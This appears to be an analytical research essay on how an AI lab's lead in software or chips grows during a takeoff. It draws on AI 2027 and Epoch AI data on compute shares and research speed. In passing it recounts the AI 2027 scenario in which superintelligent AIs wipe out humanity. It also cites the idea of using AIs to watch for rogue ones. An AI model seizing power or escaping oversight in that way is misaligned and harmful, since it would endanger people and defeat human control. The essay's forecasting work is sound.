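These are Lifland's medians, and he says he is highly uncertain about the longer period. The figures for that period also assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model. A waiting period holds back each generation of AI researchers, so the delays add up, unlike a single training delay.

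If only the leader waited, the 14-day version would use up about a third of a three-month lead by the second milestone, and the longer version would use up all of it. The lead might be longer. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan puts the American lead over China at about six months. That would cover the longer wait with only one to two and a half months to spare.

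Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, more than any plausible lead could cover without an international agreement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about slowing down, arguing that America's real advantage is having about nine times China's compute.

### Whether a lead is decisive

A lead decides the outcome only if the leader can turn it into lasting power before the rival catches up. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, thinks superintelligence would allow this. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he compares it to having nuclear weapons when an opponent has none. He argues that the first country to get superintelligence would have a strong incentive to use it immediately, perhaps for a bloodless regime change.

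Alexander concludes that even a three-month American lead could be dangerous before anyone had superintelligence. If China saw it would come second, it might consider attacking American data centres. It might also agree to a deal, which Alexander considers the best case. Both responses depend on what China expects, so a lead could cause a crisis even if it would never have been decisive.

The nuclear comparison also shows that a government may not take the opportunity a capability gap creates. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Alexander mentions that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but American leaders chose not to, and the Soviet Union built one.

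Lifland expects a smaller lead to become more valuable as AI improves. He gave AXRP several reasons:

- A company with better AIs gets more out of each chip, so it could afford to buy chips from companies with worse ones.
- It might also attract the best people.
- Its AIs could help it lobby the government, and a company with the government's backing could probably crush competitors that were nearly as capable.

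Lifland called this an intuition that might be wrong. The argument about chips is the weakest, because a rival that expected to have equally good AIs in three months would have little reason to sell. Government backing seems more important, since it could outlast the technical lead. A government that had built one company's AI into its operations might not switch when a competitor caught up.

The physical world also limits what a leader can do in three months. In the race ending, OpenBrain has superintelligence in December 2027, but building the robots and factories takes most of the next two years, and the AIs don't wipe out humanity until 2030. A rival three months behind would have its own superintelligence long before the factories were finished. In both of the scenario's endings, the lead doesn't let one side simply defeat the other. Instead, the United States and China make a deal,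 and their AIs agree on a joint successor.

Cyberattacks would be quicker than building an army. American officials in the scenario worry that a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". But the attacks that the president orders on DeepCent after the theft of Agent-2 do no serious immediate damage, because China has disconnected its main data centre from outside networks and divided it internally. The scenario is fiction, and its American AIs are slightly worse than the best human hackers at that point, but it shows the kind of defence that a rival could prepare in advance without matching the leader's AI.

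Competitors of similar strength could restrain one another in other ways. Lifland told AXRP that having several leading companies would create more centres of power, and that they could use their own AIs to watch for rogue ones. This defence depends on the other companies being close behind the leader. Alexander doubts that freely available models could serve this purpose, because they are a year or two behind and the intelligence explosion lasts only about that long. By the formula, a developer more than about ten months behind wouldn't even have a superhuman coder when the leader reached artificial superintelligence.

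A rival also has to know that it is behind. In AI 2027, OpenBrain starts using its SC in March 2027 but publicly releases nothing comparable until July, when it offers a cheaper, weaker version. By then, other American companies have nearly matched its January model. They ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but it already has the president's support. Lifland expects less secrecy in a closer race, because companies would have less time to use a model privately before releasing it.

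Lifland and his co-authors now expect a closer race, in which the leader might be only a week ahead. Even with AI 2027's original figures, the leader's multiplier at ASI would then be only 1.8 times its rival's. This smaller gap makes it harder for one company to dominate the others by capability alone. But a company that wants to pause for safety would have only a week to do so, and Lifland thinks distrust between American companies could make the race worse.

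## Separating faster research from more chips as the source of a lead

A rival with fewer chips than the leader falls further behind at every stage of takeoff, even if its AIs are just as good at research when they reach each milestone. Both labs had equal compute in the calculations of how a small lead grows, so the leader's whole advantage came from getting better software sooner.

Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by training compute, so it combines the two sources of a lead. A lab with twice its rival's effective compute might have algorithms that are twice as efficient, twice as much training compute, or an advantage of about 1.4 times in both. Its models would be equally capable in all three cases, but its future progress would differ, because a lab also needs chips to run the experiments that improve its software and to run the AIs that do the research.

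Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, one of the supplements to AI 2027, estimated how the leading company would divide its chips:

| Use | 2024 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring AIs | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls this division a best guess. He gives experiments the largest share by late 2027 because he expected AI labour to become plentiful. Running more AI researchers would then add little, since they would have too few chips for their experiments.

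### What a software lead is worth in chips

Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, so that a lab needs a third as much compute each year to train an equally capable model. A three-month lead in software is then equivalent to having 3^(3/12), or about 1.3, times as much compute. With a research speedup multiplier of 5, three months of research produce as much progress as 15 months at the human pace, so the same lead is equivalent to having 3^(15/12), or about 4, times as much compute.

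Threefold is now near the low end of the estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached that figure from the falling price of running openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put many benchmarks on a single scale, found faster improvement than earlier studies, though broadly consistent with them. Lifland estimated 6.3-fold in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025). In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

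| Software improvement per year | Value of a three-month lead at a multiplier of 1 | At a multiplier of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 times the compute | 3.9 times |
| 6.3 times | 1.6 times | 10 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 18 times |

Extending the threefold case to a multiplier of 25 would make a three-month lead worth about 960 times the compute. That figure is far too high because the calculation, like the original timelines model, doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find as research accumulates.

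The AI Futures Project's newer model allows a rough correction. With its median parameters, a tenfold gain in efficiency requires 2.1 times as much accumulated research. If efficiency has been growing threefold a year, accumulated research must have been growing by about 41% a year, so the lab has about 2.9 years' worth at its current pace. Three months at a multiplier of 25 add another 6.25 years' worth. That multiplies the total by 3.2 and efficiency by about 39, compared with 960 before the correction. At a multiplier of 5, the correction is small, lowering the efficiency gain from a factor of 3.9 to 3.1. Even 39 is probably too high for a lab with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), because the lab would have done a lot of extra research before reaching that point.

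A software lead is also worth less to a lab with fewer chips. Some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, so if two labs have the same algorithms, the one with more chips benefits more from them.

### What fewer chips cost a rival

Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule, a tenfold cut in compute reduces research speed to 40% of what it was. If the same scaling holds for smaller cuts, a rival with half the leader's chips for experiments would work at 76% of the leader's speed.

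By the calendar-time formula, the leader takes about 10.3 months to get from a superhuman coder (SC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). A rival working at 76% of the leader's speed takes 13.5 months, so if it reaches SC three months after the leader, it reaches ASI just over six months after. When the leader reaches ASI, the rival's multiplier is about 31, compared with 67 if it had as many chips as the leader. The rival's research is also slower at any given multiplier, so the leader is working about 86 times as fast as the rival, compared with 30 times if they had equal numbers of chips.

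The result depends on how much experiments matter and how long takeoff lasts. In each row of the table, the rival has half the leader's compute and starts three months behind.

| Assumption | Rival's speed | Lead at ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 40% rule | 76% | 6 months |
| 60% instead of 40%, the median answer in the forecast's poll | 86% | 5 months |
| Compute has a weight of two-thirds in research, as Ho and Whitfill guess | 63% | 9 months |
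| 40% rule, with the rival running as many AI researchers as the leader | 70% | 7 months |
| 40% rule, with a two-year takeoff | 76% | 11 months |

The fourth row accounts for the chips that run the AI researchers. On Dean's figures for late 2027, these chips make up only 6% of the leader's compute. A rival with half the compute could match the leader's AI workforce by using 12% of its own, but it would have to take the extra chips from its experiments.

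In a slower takeoff, a short lead matters less between labs with equal compute, but a lab with more chips has more time to extend its lead, as the last row shows.

A rival can compensate for a smaller training run by improving its software, but a shortage of chips for experiments slows the research itself. To build an SC with half the leader's training compute, the rival must first make its software twice as efficient as the leader's was when it reached SC. The rival's three-month delay therefore already includes the time needed for that improvement. If human researchers triple software efficiency each year, doubling it takes them seven or eight months, but at a multiplier of 5 it takes only about a month and a half.

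### What the takeoff forecast leaves out

The takeoff forecast holds compute fixed, but in a forecast published alongside it, Dean expected the leading company's average compute to grow from the equivalent of 7 million H100s in the first quarter of 2027 to 15 million in the fourth. Over the same period, the share going to experiments would rise from 14% to 35%. Together, these changes would give researchers more than five times as much compute for experiments. By the 40% rule, that alone would make research about twice as fast by the end of the year, on top of the multipliers.

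The increase may be too large. In Dean's figures, OpenAI spent ten times as much on training runs as on experiments in 2024, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that experiments took the larger share. If labs already spend heavily on experiments, they have less compute to move from training.

More chips for everyone would shorten takeoff without favouring any particular lab. A lab's lead in calendar time depends on how the chips are divided among labs, which the takeoff forecast doesn't model.

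In his model of AI compute, Dean expected the world's stock to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s. He expected the leading company's share to rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. For illustration, he assumed that OpenAI would be the leader. Google's AI developers would have 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's AI developers 6%. Chinese efforts to build advanced AI would have 12%, increasingly pooled in a single national project.

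These shares don't give OpenBrain much of an advantage over Google, its closest American competitor. With four-fifths of OpenBrain's chips, Google would work at about 92% of OpenBrain's speed and fall only about one more month behind over the whole takeoff. OpenBrain's clear lead in the story therefore has to come mostly from better software.

Lifland later gave more weight to chips. He told AXRP that OpenAI's early lead came mostly from a head start in compute, so the AI 2027 team should have expected a close race if it had guessed that compute would not be very concentrated. Dean's forecast already suggested this, and Lifland recalled that the team did much of its compute work early in the project.

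### How the labs divide the supply

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 also show several labs with large supplies of compute. The last column of the table applies the 40% rule, assuming that every lab spends the same fraction of its compute on experiments.

| Lab | Compute at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Compared with OpenAI | Research speed from compute alone |
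|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) | 100% | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) | 91% | 96% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) | 68% | 86% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) | 57% | 80% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | 35% | 66% |

Dean was roughly right about the leader's growing share of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, while Dean had expected the leader to have about 9% around then. But OpenAI's competitors were growing too, and the labs could all expand quickly without taking chips from one another because the five largest together probably still used less than half of the world's supply.

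Anthropic has since been catching up with OpenAI. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year while OpenAI's is growing threefold. If compute grows in line with spending, Anthropic would have about 90% as much as OpenAI by the end of 2026.

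OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are already close. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives them scores of 166 and 164, respectively, on its capabilities index in September 2026. Anthropic was slightly ahead on software engineering, although it started the year with about a third less compute than OpenAI.

Total compute is also an imperfect measure of research compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its chips for research and development and the other half to serve customers, so a lab with half as many chips and hardly any customers could have matched its research compute. A company that expects a fast takeoff could move chips from customers to research, as Dean expected the leader to do, but it would give up revenue that helps pay for more chips.

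Chinese companies face a much larger gap. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. By the 40% rule, a rival that started three months behind with a tenth of the leader's experiment compute would finish takeoff about 18 months behind. The Chinese project in Dean's forecast has three-fifths of the leader's compute, a share that depends on China pooling its chips.

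### How long each advantage lasts

Software leads are usually short. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other labs built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Epoch AI finds that the best models with publicly available weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

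Matching an existing model takes much less compute than being the first to reach its level of capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability halves every two months. At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match one of the leader's models in just under seven months, though the leader would have a better model by then.

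Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Training on a stronger model's answers might narrow the gap several-fold, but the leader can keep its best models private. Even a lab that instantly understood a new algorithm would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the cost of their own research.

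A lead in chips takes longer to close. AI chips need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and Dean expected the supply of these to limit growth in chip production to about 1.65-fold a year through 2027. Finished chips also need data centres and power. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt-scale projects were running late.

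Money doesn't remove these delays. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease. The money is released in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. On the forecast's ten-month timetable from SC to ASI, a lab that placed a similar order when its rival reached an SC would still be waiting for some of the chips when the rival reached ASI.

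A compute advantage can also renew a software lead. If the leading lab's algorithms leak, the lab can use its extra chips to run more experiments and find better algorithms. A lab that leads only in software has to keep making better discoveries with fewer experiments.

But a lab can gain chips much faster by renting them than by building data centres. Lifland suggested that a leader could buy chips from weaker rivals, and something close to this has already happened. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equalled a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 and about half of xAI's.

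The deal shows that a competitor will rent out its chips when the price is high enough. It is weaker evidence that a competitor would do so during a takeoff, when it might need those chips to catch up. xAI was also planning a large expansion of Colossus 2, so it was not giving up on building its own AI.

Rented chips are also easier to lose. Five large technology companies, including Google and Meta, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and Google supplies Anthropic while competing with it. *IPO前的军备竞赛* (龙, 2026), a Chinese-language article on Anthropic's contracts, reports that either side can cancel Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, xAI's parent company, on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX decided early in a takeoff that Anthropic was getting too far ahead, it could take the chips back months before Anthropic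 reached ASI.
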